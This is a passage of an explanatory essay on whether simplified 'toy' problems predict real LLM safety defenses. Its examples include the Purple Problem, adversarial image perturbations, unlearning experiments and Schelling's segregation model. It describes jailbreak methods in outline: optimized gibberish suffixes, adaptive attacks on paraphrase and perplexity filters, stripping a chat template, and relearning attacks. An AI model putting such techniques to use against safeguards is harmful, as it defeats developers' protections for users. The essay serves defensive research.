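# When toy problems can be trusted to predict which LLM safety defenses work

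## What is a toy problem in LLM safety, and what is it asked to predict?

A toy problem is a deliberately simplified task, model or dataset that researchers study to learn about something more complicated, called the target system. In research on the safety of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), the target system is usually a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, together with its developer's safeguards. Frontier systems are expensive to experiment on, their developers publish few details about them, and people can disagree about whether a given output counts as a failure. So researchers often try a safeguard on something smaller and cleaner, then use the result to draw a conclusion about the target system.

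### Jailbreaks and defenses

Developers train chatbots to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a piece of malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce the prohibited output anyway. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task formally. Given a harmful goal $G$ and a judge that decides whether a response fulfills it, the attacker looks for a prompt $P$ such that

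$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{True}.$$

$P$ may be any text of any length. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists types of attack that have worked, including role-play, persuasion, machine-optimized gibberish and very long inputs.

A defense is any measure meant to stop this. Safety fine-tuning is extra training on examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses, so that the model itself tends to refuse. This training can cover only a finite set of prompts, and an attacker can look for prompts unlike any of them. Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data to cover some of those prompts too. Other defenses don't change the model. Input checks screen or rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model, for instance with a classifier that flags suspicious requests, and output filters screen the response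 before it reaches the user.

Developers of deployed systems usually combine several of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth and compares it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adversarial training is now used on almost all state-of-the-art models and layered systems are increasingly common, yet attackers still succeed at a high rate. How well systems resist jailbreaks varies a lot by developer. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tried widely accessible jailbreaks on frontier systems in weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking, the two areas where developers have worked hardest on safeguards. Some systems resisted the types of jailbreak tested, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

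### How researchers test a defense

The usual score is the defense success rate (DSR), the share of attack attempts in which no prohibited output appears. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, write it as

$$\mathrm{DSR}(A) = \Pr_{x \sim A}\left[L(x) \notin D^{*}\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt drawn from an attack $A$, $L(x)$ is the system's response and $D^{*}$ is the set of unsafe responses. The attack success rate is the complement, $1 - \mathrm{DSR}$.

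A hypothetical example shows how much the DSR depends on $A$. A company builds an input filter and tests it on 200 jailbreaks that circulated online the year before. The system stops 190 of them, for a DSR of 95%. This is a static test because it uses a fixed set of attacks that nobody designed for this filter. Then a tester who knows how the filter works writes 200 new attacks, which makes them adaptive. The unchanged system stops 60 of these, for a DSR of 30%.

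Both numbers are correct for the attacks that produced them. But a defense has to hold against whatever an attacker tries, so the DSR under any one attack is only an upper bound on the defense's strength, as Kim and colleagues point out. After the second test, the company knows its system stops at most 30% of a determined attacker's attempts, and a better tester might lower that figure. Even at a 95% DSR, an attacker who makes twenty attempts would get through at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, if the attempts succeed independently.

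A system can also get a DSR of 100% by refusing every request. To catch defenses that refuse too much, Chao and colleagues pair each of the 100 kinds of misuse in their test with a harmless request on the same topic.

Whether an attack is fair depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adds that the threat model should also specify who moves first. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender has a large advantage, because they can collect samples of the attack and train on them. When the defender moves first, every later attacker can study the defense. A static test in effect makes the attacker go first, a restriction real attackers rarely accept.

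NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sets out standard terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and at most can send inputs and look at the results. Gray-box covers everything in between. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box because they use knowledge of the defense, but in practice an attacker with only a chat window can also adapt, by learning through trial and error what a filter blocks and working around it.

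### Eight steps out of 255

The field's first standard toy problem predates chatbots and concerns images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a correctly classified photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet a neural network would label it an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples. The changes had to be chosen carefully. In one comparison on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but changes designed for that network, roughly a sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Average-case performance was therefore a very poor guide to the worst case. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, so the weakness was not specific to one model.

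To study this fault, researchers needed a rule for what an attacker may do. Without one the problem is trivial, since anyone can make a classifier answer "dog" by replacing the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The rule that became standard limits how far each pixel may move. Image files store the brightness of each color at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. In symbols, if $x$ is the image with values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\delta$ is the change, the attacker needs

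$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255} \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \ne y,$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. This is the bounded-perturbation problem. The score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change the rule permits.

Researchers can't check every allowed change to an image, because a picture in CIFAR-10, the usual dataset, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each), and each number can take up to 17 values within the limit. They instead run strong attacks and report how many images the model still classifies correctly. Like DSR, this result is an upper bound on robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) standardized the procedure in *RobustBench* with a fixed ensemble of four attacks and a public leaderboard,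 and they invite adaptive attacks wherever the ensemble might overestimate a model's robustness.

The most influential defense on this problem is adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had an early version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its usual mathematical form:

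$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change that most increases the classifier's error $\mathcal{L}$. The outer part represents the defender, who adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to keep that worst-case error small. A network trained this way correctly classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images under the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried.

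Progress since then has been slow. By 2021, the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard classified about 66.6% of attacked images correctly. The most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28%. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. After more than a decade, a change of eight steps per value still defeats the best listed defense on about a quarter of these small images. Rando and colleagues describe the problem as still largely unsolved.

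People doubted early on that any of this was relevant to security. Gilmer and colleagues looked at the examples that defense papers gave as motivation. The most popular was a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car, and they observed that a vandal could simply knock the sign over. They found no compelling case in which a real attacker would have to keep a change indistinguishable, which suggests that the standard toy's attacker is too weak. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticized the same attacker as too conspicuous, because changes of 8/255 are so large that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. It also found that results on low-resolution pictures do not generalize well to sharper ones.

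### Four ways to simplify

Researchers who build a toy problem for LLMs can simplify at least four different things, and each carries its own risk.

Toy problems can simplify the definition of harm. Misclassification is easy to score, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and scoring it is error-prone. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. A string-matching judge agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the best LLM judge agreed 90.7% of the time. Even with the best judge's error rates, a defense that let through 2% of attacks would be reported as letting through about 13%, and nearly all of those would be false alarms. A toy problem can avoid these errors by replacing harm with something a computer can check exactly. In the Purple Problem of Kim and colleagues, for example, the only prohibited output is the word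 "purple". This simplification leaves out the dispute over what should count as harmful, and any weakness that comes from drawing that line in the wrong place.

A toy problem can use a small model. Kim and colleagues worked with models of about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), whose weights anyone can download. Access to the weights makes white-box attacks possible and lets other people repeat the experiment, which is hard with a commercial system that its developer may update without notice. But a small model may lack abilities that matter to attacks and defenses on a large one. For example, it may be worse at both understanding a disguised request and answering it.

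A third shortcut is synthetic data, meaning prompts written by a program or another LLM rather than collected from real users and attackers. ChatGPT wrote the 3,552 questions in the Purple Problem, for example. Synthetic prompts are inexpensive and have clean labels, but prompts from one source may resemble each other more than real traffic does. A defense can then appear to generalize when it has mostly learned patterns specific to that source.

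Toy problems can also restrict the attacker, as the 8/255 rule does. Comparable rules for LLMs are easy to invent. Rando and colleagues mention limiting jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length or to bounded changes to a sentence, but note that the field has largely avoided such limits. One reason is that jailbreaks suggest no natural limit on the prompt, since instructions for making explosives are prohibited whatever the prompt was. In the picture problem, the right answer depends on the input, so limiting the change keeps that answer fixed.

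Toy problems simplify different things. The Purple Problem simplifies the harm, model and data but gives the attacker white-box access and a free choice of prompt. The picture problem uses real photographs but restricts what the attacker can do. The objection "it's only a toy" therefore means something different for each problem, and an argument that a toy result should hold in the target system has to address the particular simplifications behind that result.

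Toy problems are easy to confuse with benchmarks and model organisms. A benchmark is a standard test with fixed tasks and scoring, built so that people can compare results. A problem is a toy because of how much it leaves out, so a benchmark can be built on a toy problem, as RobustBench is, or on tasks meant to be realistic misuse, as JailbreakBench is. A model organism, named after the flies and mice used in biology, is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a fault, such as a hidden trigger for bad behavior, so that they can study the fault or test whether a method detects it. The model and the task around it may be quite realistic, but the fault was put there artificially, so the main worry is whether it behaves like one that arose in ordinary training.

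### Four predictions

People ask toy problems for different kinds of prediction, and a toy that is good for one may be useless for another.

Toy problems are most commonly used to predict failure, on the reasoning that a defense that broke on the toy problem will also break in the target system. Rando and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole field, writing that without progress on carefully scoped problems there is little hope for the fuzzier ones. Toy problems are also used to predict that a defense will succeed in deployment because it held on the toy. Mądry and colleagues were cautiously hopeful about this, calling robustness against well-defined attackers a "stepping stone" toward fully resistant models.

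Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". A classifier that withstands every attack must withstand the small ones, so failure on small perturbations rules out general robustness, but success on them doesn't justify a confident prediction of success elsewhere. The inference from failure is guaranteed only for the system that was tested. If the toy problem uses a smaller model or a different prohibited output, failure there no longer entails failure in the target system, and anyone predicting it has to argue for the connection.

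A leaderboard suggests a more modest prediction, that defenses will rank in the same order once deployed. Suppose two defenses score 90% and 70% on a toy problem, then 40% and 20% in a deployed system. The toy scores greatly overstated how safe both defenses are but still ranked them correctly.

Finally, a toy problem may predict why a defense fails. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, so thousands of tiny changes to the input that all push the output the same way add up to a large change. An explanation like this can hold for the target system even when the toy problem's numbers don't, and a developer can use it to decide what to repair. But it is harder to check than the other three kinds of prediction, because the defense may fail as predicted for a different reason.

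"Robustness" has different meanings in machine learning and the philosophy of science. In machine learning, adversarial robustness is a system's ability to behave as intended on inputs chosen to make it fail. In the philosophy of science, robustness analysis means checking whether a result still holds when the assumptions of the models that produced it are changed. A finding that a certain defense is fragile could therefore be robust in the philosophers' sense, if it held in many different toy problems. "Transfer" also has two meanings. Security researchers speak of attacks that transfer from one model to another, but here a toy result transfers when it also holds in the target system.

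Researchers disagree about when a toy result about a defense can be expected to transfer, and for which of these predictions. Gilmer and colleagues dismissed most of the defense papers of their day as studies of "abstract, toy games" with no tie to a specific security concern. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues for splitting LLM security into simpler sub-problems that researchers can measure properly. Both could be right about different toy problems. Telling those problems apart requires evidence from cases where toy results did and did not transfer. It also requires some explanation of how researchers can learn about a target from a model that barely resembles it, which philosophers of science have studied under the name of minimal models.

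## What can be learned from a model that does not resemble the real system?

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of racial segregation in cities. It consists of two kinds of piece on a checkerboard, with no streets, rents or landlords. Philosophers of science mostly agree that people learned something about real cities from it, but they disagree about how that was possible when the model is so unlike a city.

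*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) describes a version that anyone can run with a roll of dimes and a roll of pennies. The player draws an eight-by-eight grid and scatters the coins over it, leaving some squares empty. Each coin represents a person, who is content if at least a third of the neighbors, counting diagonals, are of the same kind. A person with eight neighbors is therefore content with three of the same kind and five of the other. The player moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, even if this makes other coins discontented, and continues until every coin is content. The dimes and pennies tend very strongly to end up sharply separated. Sugden, also an economist, checked this with a computer program and got the same result.

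Segregation this sharp arises on the checkerboard without deliberate policy or residents who strongly prefer it, contrary to a common view that it must come from one or the other. But the checkerboard also leaves out income, house prices, discrimination by lenders and most other things that shape a real city.

Philosophers call a model like this minimal. In the strict sense at issue here, a minimal model neither resembles its target nor obeys the regularities that people accept as governing it. (Batterman and Rice use the term differently, for a model that explains why very different systems behave alike.)

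### An imaginary city as one more city

One defense of unrealistic models is that they isolate a single cause, as a laboratory experiment does, by leaving out whatever might interfere. Sugden doubts that this describes Schelling's model. Schelling invented his checkerboard city, and no one could arrive at it by removing features from a real city such as Norwich.

This creates a problem, which Sugden states in general terms. Let $x$ be the outcome (the amount of segregation), $v_1$ the cause of interest (how much people mind being outnumbered), and $v_2, \dots, v_n$ everything else that might matter. Running the model establishes how $x$ depends on $v_1$ when

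$$v_2 = v_2^*,\; \dots,\; v_n = v_n^*,$$

where the starred values are the model's own: a square grid, two kinds of people, identical tastes. Schelling wanted a conclusion about cities where those variables have quite different values, and no deduction leads there. He could have listed every assumption as a condition ("if people lived on a grid, and if they came in two kinds, and if ..."), but then his claim would have been a theorem about checkerboards. Toy problems for LLMs have the same gap. In the Purple Problem, the starred values include a small model and a single prohibited word.

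Sugden's answer is induction. Someone who learns that housing is segregated in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect the same of Cleveland, because similar forces are probably at work there. Sugden proposes treating the checkerboard as another city on the list, which happens to be imaginary. If $F$ is a cause and $R$ a result, the model can then support inferences of three kinds:

- **Explanation.** $F$ causes $R$ in the model, and both $F$ and $R$ occur in the real world, so there is reason to believe that $F$ causes $R$ there too.
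- **Prediction.** $F$ causes $R$ in the model, and $F$ occurs in the real world, so there is reason to expect $R$.
- **Abduction.** $F$ causes $R$ in the model, and $R$ occurs in the real world, so there is reason to suspect $F$.

A researcher makes this kind of prediction when they find a weakness that breaks a defense on a toy problem and expect it to break the deployed version too.

How much confidence such an inference deserves depends on what Sugden calls the model's credibility. He compares it to the credibility of a realistic novel, whose events never happened but which a reader accepts could have. In a credible model, the assumptions fit together and don't seem to have been picked just to get a particular answer. They also fit what people know about causes in the real world. For example, psychological and sociological evidence supports Schelling's assumption that many people have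 at least mild preferences about their neighbors. The details needn't match any real place, just as a novelist can make a typical middle-aged Englishman 48 and have him live in Ipswich.

Sugden admits that these criteria are incomplete and that nobody has succeeded in justifying induction. The criteria are also harder to apply to AI. Readers can judge whether Schelling's people are believable because they have spent their lives among people, but nobody has that kind of familiarity with a network of hundreds of billions of parameters. The inventor of a toy LLM problem may therefore find it credible when that impression is only weak evidence.

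### What a mere possibility can refute

In 2009 the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff took over the idea of credibility but dropped the inference to actual cities. On his definition, people learn from a model if considering it justifiably changes their confidence in a hypothesis about the world. Using a model to think up a hypothesis isn't enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can judge whether a model is credible by imagining the world it describes, much as they judge a novel, even if that world resembles no real place.
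2. If the model is credible, the situation it describes is a relevant possibility.
3. Some hypotheses about the world assert that something is necessary or impossible.
4. A relevant possibility that conflicts with such a hypothesis is a reason to have less confidence in it.

It follows that people can learn from a minimal model.

In Schelling's case, let $R$ stand for sharp segregation and $S$ for strongly racist preferences, and leave deliberate policy aside. The old view was that segregation necessarily comes from such preferences. The model supports the claim that segregation is possible without them. With $\Box$ for "necessarily" and $\Diamond$ for "possibly", these are

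$$\Box(R \rightarrow S) \quad\text{and}\quad \Diamond(R \wedge \neg S),$$

and they can't both be true.

A single possible case can refute the claim that something must happen, but it is not evidence against the claim that it usually happens. Someone who thinks that segregation in American cities came mostly from prejudice and policy can accept all of the checkerboard model's results without changing that view.

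The second premise is the weakest. Sjölin Wirling (2021), in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, points out that novels can be coherent and still describe things that can't happen. The police in Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen, and an early twentieth-century story has a giant generator disturbing the ether, a substance physicists of the time believed in. A reader who didn't know the physics would have had no reason to find the second story incredible. So credibility is evidence of possibility only when the person judging it has the right background knowledge, and defenders of minimal models haven't specified what that knowledge is or how anyone gets it.

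The kind of possibility matters too. Faster-than-light travel may be possible in the widest sense philosophers use, but that doesn't refute the claim that the laws of physics forbid it. Physical possibility doesn't help much with Schelling's model either, because nobody thought the laws of physics ruled out segregation among tolerant neighbors. His model concerns a narrower kind of possibility, which Sjölin Wirling thinks philosophers have yet to define.

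### Can a model with no link to its target support anything?

Fumagalli (2015), in *No Learning from Minimal Models*, rejects the whole argument. He argues that considering a minimal model can't teach anyone about a real target unless they add further information or presuppositions about that target. In a longer paper, *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016), he argues that defenders face a dilemma over what "minimal" means. If a minimal model has no similarity or other link to its target, it is unclear what could justify a change of confidence about the target. If "minimal" also covers models whose links to a target nobody has yet worked out, the claim that we can learn from minimal models becomes trivial, since such a model may well resemble its target after all. Fumagalli also notes that people can find some similarity between almost any two things, and if no model is strictly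 minimal, the claim is empty.

Sjölin Wirling's point about background knowledge seems to me to favor Fumagalli, although it comes from a different direction.

Schelling's readers could apply his checkerboard of coins to real people only because they already knew something about real people, which is that they can feel uneasy when heavily outnumbered.

Defenders reasonably reply that the background knowledge wasn't enough either. People knew about mild preferences long before 1971 and still believed that sharp segregation required strong ones. Working through the model showed them a consequence of something they already accepted.

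Lorenzo Casini took a middle position in 2014, using two simulations of asset prices in which many simple traders buy and sell by fixed rules. He argued that a model can have minimal links to the world and still help to explain how real markets work, as long as its results hold outside the model. Whether they do depends on the principles used to build the model, which need not involve isolating a single cause. Fumagalli answers that Casini allows some link between model and world, and so isn't defending the thesis under attack. Fumagalli is right, but this makes the dispute smaller than the papers' titles suggest. As Fumagalli notes, even Grüne-Yanoff holds that minimal models don't support hypotheses about particular real situations without empirical information. Someone deciding whether to rely on a toy problem should therefore state its link to the target explicitly, so that other people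 can dispute it.

### Explaining how something could happen

Many philosophers describe what Schelling offered as a how-possibly explanation. The philosopher of history William Dray introduced the term in 1957 for explanations of how an event could have happened when people had thought it impossible. Later writers dropped that condition. Fumagalli, for instance, uses the term for any explanation that aims to identify possible causes. In symbols, a how-actually explanation asserts "$R$ because $F$", and a how-possibly explanation asserts only

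$$\Diamond(R \text{ because } F).$$

This is stronger than the claim that $R$ can occur without $S$, because it also includes a cause. According to Çevik (2025), the dominant view among philosophers who think economic models explain anything is that these models mostly explain in this how-possibly sense.

Possible explanations are easy to propose, however, and *How-Possibly Explanations in Economics: Anything Goes?* (Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien, 2020) describes how to assess them as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that "possible" has two meanings. Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out, and objectively possible if it could happen regardless of what we know. The less we know, the more explanations are epistemically possible. Developers publish so little about frontier systems that outsiders can propose dozens of causes for any failure without contradicting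 a known fact.

The philosopher of biology Patrick Forber makes a related distinction between global and local constraints. An evolutionary explanation can be consistent with everything biologists know about evolution in general (the global constraints) but conflict with what they know about a particular species (the local constraints). A how-possibly explanation that fits both is a more serious candidate than one that has been checked only against the global constraints.

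A just-so story, named after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, fits the fact it was made for and has nothing else in its favor. A useful how-possibly explanation may also contradict a belief that people really held, or add a cause they had overlooked. There is independent evidence that the cause operates in the target, or at least a way to look for it. Finally, removing the cause from the model removes the result. Schelling's model meets all three conditions. On the last, Sugden notes that segregated neighborhoods don't form if people don't care at all who their neighbors are.

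Suppose a company's input filter misses harmful requests in Welsh, and a researcher suspects that the filter's training data contained too little Welsh. She trains a small classifier on data that is almost all English and finds that it also misses Welsh requests, but that adding Welsh examples fixes the problem. The company can now check how much Welsh its own data contains. Even if it finds plenty, the toy was useful because the check rules out one possible cause. A classifier with a rule that lets all Welsh through would have reproduced the failure equally well without helping to explain it.

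Grüne-Yanoff's *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* distinguishes five types of learning that how-possibly models allow, with examples from economics, biology, psychology and sociology. A model's usefulness therefore depends partly on what someone wants to learn from it.

### The forgotten digits

The link between model and target is easiest to state when the model belongs to the class that the hypothesis is about. For example, people once claimed that nothing could behave intelligently without some vital ingredient. An intelligent machine built without that ingredient would refute the claim, however little it resembled an animal. Similarly, a small neural network can refute a claim about all neural networks without resembling a large one, because it belongs to the class. Schelling's checkerboard, by contrast, isn't a city, so his readers have to imagine one.

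A claim like this came up in research on unlearning, a defense that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that no jailbreak can bring it out. The standard test is a relearning attack. The attacker has the model's weights, trains it further on some of the removed material, and sees how quickly the ability returns. The ideal is an oracle, a model that developers train from scratch on data without the dangerous material. An oracle is expensive, so unlearning methods usually start from the existing model and adjust its outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe the aspiration behind these methods as oracle matching: outputs that nobody could tell apart from the oracle's. The hope rests on a general claim:

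> Every neural network whose outputs match the oracle's on both the retained and the forgotten material is as hard to reteach as the oracle.

Experiments on language models were slow, so the team first tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. *Omniscaling to MNIST*, a post by team member Alex Cloud, describes the work and makes a general case for such experiments. The goal was to make a network forget the digits 2 through 9 but retain 0 and 1. Leni Shor and Alex Infanger fine-tuned a base network until its outputs on all ten digits nearly matched those of an oracle, a network that had never seen 2 through 9. Then they trained the fine-tuned network on the forgotten digits and compared it with the oracle and with a network that started from random weights.

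The matched network was much easier to retrain than either of the other two networks. Before retraining, it had responded to a picture of a 7 almost exactly like a network that had never seen one, yet its weights still held information about the forgotten digits. This is a counterexample to the general claim. Fumagalli's objection does not apply, because the claim covers every neural network, including this one.

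Shor and Infanger concluded more broadly that probably no pattern of outputs on the two sets of digits would guarantee robust unlearning. This goes somewhat beyond the counterexample, because the outputs were almost equal, not identical, and the small remaining differences might matter. They also acknowledge that some other fine-tuning method could work better than imitating an oracle, though they consider that imitation very hard to beat.

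The experiment also leaves open whether the claim holds for language models, since a claim that is false of neural networks in general can still be true of one kind. Someone could argue that a digit classifier gives only ten scores per picture, while a language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so matching a language model's outputs constrains the weights much more tightly. One commenter on Cloud's post objected that MNIST is so easy that networks trained on it often do nothing interesting. That doesn't make the universal claim true, but it is a reason not to assume that a language model would behave the same way.

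### From digits to Korean

Lee and colleagues then ran the test on two small language models of their own. The first had 100 million parameters and was trained on a billion tokens (word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean. It had to forget the Korean, so its oracle was trained only on the English. The second had 300 million parameters and was trained on arithmetic and English text. It had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

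In each setting they trained two students to imitate the oracle. One started from the model that already had the unwanted ability, and the other from random weights. Training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the oracle's predictions and the student's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{oracle}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}) = \sum_{t} p_{\text{oracle}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{oracle}}(t)}{p_{\text{student}}(t)},$$

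where the sum runs over possible next tokens $t$. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical, and it fell toward zero for both students. The researchers then attacked both students and the oracle with 500 steps of retraining on the forgotten material, trying ten learning rates and keeping the attacker's best result at each point.

The student that started from the knowledgeable model relearned much faster than the oracle, while the one that started from random weights relearned at about the oracle's speed. Both had learned to give nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The claim can't be saved by limiting it to language models, since a claim about all language models is false if it fails for these two. The result doesn't show what would happen in a frontier model, which is thousands of times larger. Testing that directly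 would require training a frontier-scale oracle.

The result from the student with random weights also suggested a repair. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning, then distilled the result into a fresh network. With one method, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 86.75% to 1.25%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. Under attack, models that had only been unlearned quickly regained the lost ability, while distilled models relearned it much more slowly, in some cases at close to the oracle's speed.

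Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried a partly damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the original weights to discard. Damaging the weights more made the model more resistant to relearning, but repairing it then took more training. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute.

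This success carried over less well than the refutation did. Lee and colleagues used the method to try to make Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion parameters, forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The method again made relearning harder, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 4.88%. Its trade-off between safety and ability was similar to that of other methods, which it had clearly beaten on Korean and arithmetic.

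The comparison is inexact because Gemma was damaged less than the toy models. The toy experiments used $\alpha = 0.6$, but Gemma could not recover from that much damage. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 25%, which is what guessing among four answers would give, so the researchers used $\alpha = 0.25$ instead. They attribute Gemma's failure to recover to too little retraining. Repairing the toy models at $\alpha = 0.6$ took about 35% of the original amount of training data for language and 20% for arithmetic, whereas Gemma got 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of its original two trillion. Matching the toy proportions would take 400 to 700 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues expect that a developer with the original data and enough computing power would avoid the problem, but their experiments on Gemma didn't test this.

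## If a defense fails on a simple problem, will it fail on a harder one?

A safeguard that can't stop a language model from writing one particular word seems unlikely to stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Kim and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the Purple Problem in 2024. Whether this inference holds depends on what "simple" means.

### One forbidden word

Kim and colleagues split a defense into two stages. Developers first define which outputs are unsafe, with written rules or labeled examples, then enforce that definition by training the model, screening prompts or checking responses. Nobody can write down the true set of unsafe outputs $D^*$, so developers work with an approximation $\hat{D}$. An attacker can exploit a gap in the definition by asking for something harmful that $\hat{D}$ misses, or get past the enforcement and obtain a response that $\hat{D}$ covers.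 When someone jailbreaks a commercial chatbot, it is often hard to tell which happened.

In the Purple Problem, an output is unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple". The defense can use this exact definition ($\hat{D} = D^*$), so any failure must come from enforcement.

The 3,552 questions cover 17 topics, from science to fairy tales. Kim and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to put the word "purple" in each one, because one model used the word in over 80% of its answers to such questions, compared with about 50% for questions that only had "purple" as their answer. They used 2,841 questions for training, 426 for choosing settings and 285 for testing. With no defense, their three models, Llama-IT, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, all open-weight chat models of the time, avoided the word on only 11% to 15% of the test questions.

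The first defense was fine-tuning the models with direct preference optimization to prefer answers without the word. ChatGPT wrote the training data, which paired an answer containing the word with one that avoided it for each question. All three models then scored 100% on the test questions, and their answers still made sense. For example, when asked what red and blue make, one model described a color "intermediate between the two". A tenth of the training data was enough to reach 100%.

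A program then attacked the models by searching for a string of gibberish that, when added to a question, would make a model begin its reply with the forbidden word. Under this attack, the fine-tuned models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Training on more data slowed the search but didn't stop it from succeeding.

Kim and colleagues next tried adversarial training, attaching such strings to half of the training questions. The retrained models had a defense success rate of 100% against new strings that the program had optimized against their earlier versions. But when the program optimized strings against the retrained models, the rate fell to 8.7% on Llama-IT and 0% on Vicuna.

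The adversarially trained Llama-2-chat held out longer. With its chat template in place, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends, it never wrote "purple" under attack. The closest anyone came was getting the word in a jumble of capital and small letters, which the definition doesn't count. The attack worked only after Kim and colleagues removed the template, and the rate then fell to 7.7%. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the template, but a customer typing into a chat window can't.

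Adversarial training also made the defense less effective in French. Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and counted how often the models avoided "violet", the French for purple. The fine-tuned models avoided it at least 98% of the time, although their training had been in English. After adversarial training, the rate fell to 68% for Llama-IT, 73% for Llama-2-chat and 25% for Vicuna, which had scored 24% with no defense.

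They also added three input defenses to the fine-tuned models. One had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, which should destroy any gibberish in it. Another showed the model four examples of refusals before the user's question. The last rejected prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. The attackers then adapted to each defense by getting the paraphraser to leave the gibberish unchanged, searching for new strings with the refusal examples in the prompt, and using ordinary prose to lower the perplexity.

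The table gives the lowest and highest defense success rates, in percent, that Kim and colleagues measured across the three models. In the static tests, the attack strings came from a search against the fine-tuned model without the extra defense.

| Defense | Ordinary questions | Static test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9–15.1 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | – | 0–3.5 |
| Adversarial training | 99.3–100 | 100 | 0–8.7 |
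| Paraphrasing | 100 | 99.6–100 | 10.2–37.5 |
| Example refusals | 100 | 0–100 | 0–6.7 |
| Perplexity check | 100 | 100 | 0–24.2 |

Kim and colleagues wrote that these failures cast "serious doubt" on whether such methods can enforce more complicated definitions. The 2025 survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* reports the result more flatly, as a finding that current defense methods are "not robust enough".

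### What "easier" has to mean

Spelled out, the reasoning from purple to real harm goes something like this:

1. Keeping a model from writing "purple" is easier, in every relevant respect, than keeping it from producing harmful content.
2. A defense that works on a harder problem also works on an easier one.
3. These defenses don't keep a model from writing "purple".
4. Therefore, they won't keep a model from producing harmful content.

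The conclusion follows if "easier" means the same thing throughout. Step 2 is true only if "easier" means easier to defend, but people readily accept that the purple rule is easier because it is easier to state and check. These are different properties. For example, a rule against blinking is easier to state and check than a rule against rudeness, but almost nobody could follow it for ten minutes, while most people can go that long without being rude.

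There is a case in which the inference is airtight. Let $X$ be the set of prompts an attacker may use and $D$ the set of outputs that count as unsafe, and suppose that the toy problem and the target involve the same system $L$. If

$$X_{\text{toy}} \subseteq X_{\text{target}} \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\text{toy}} \subseteq D_{\text{target}},$$

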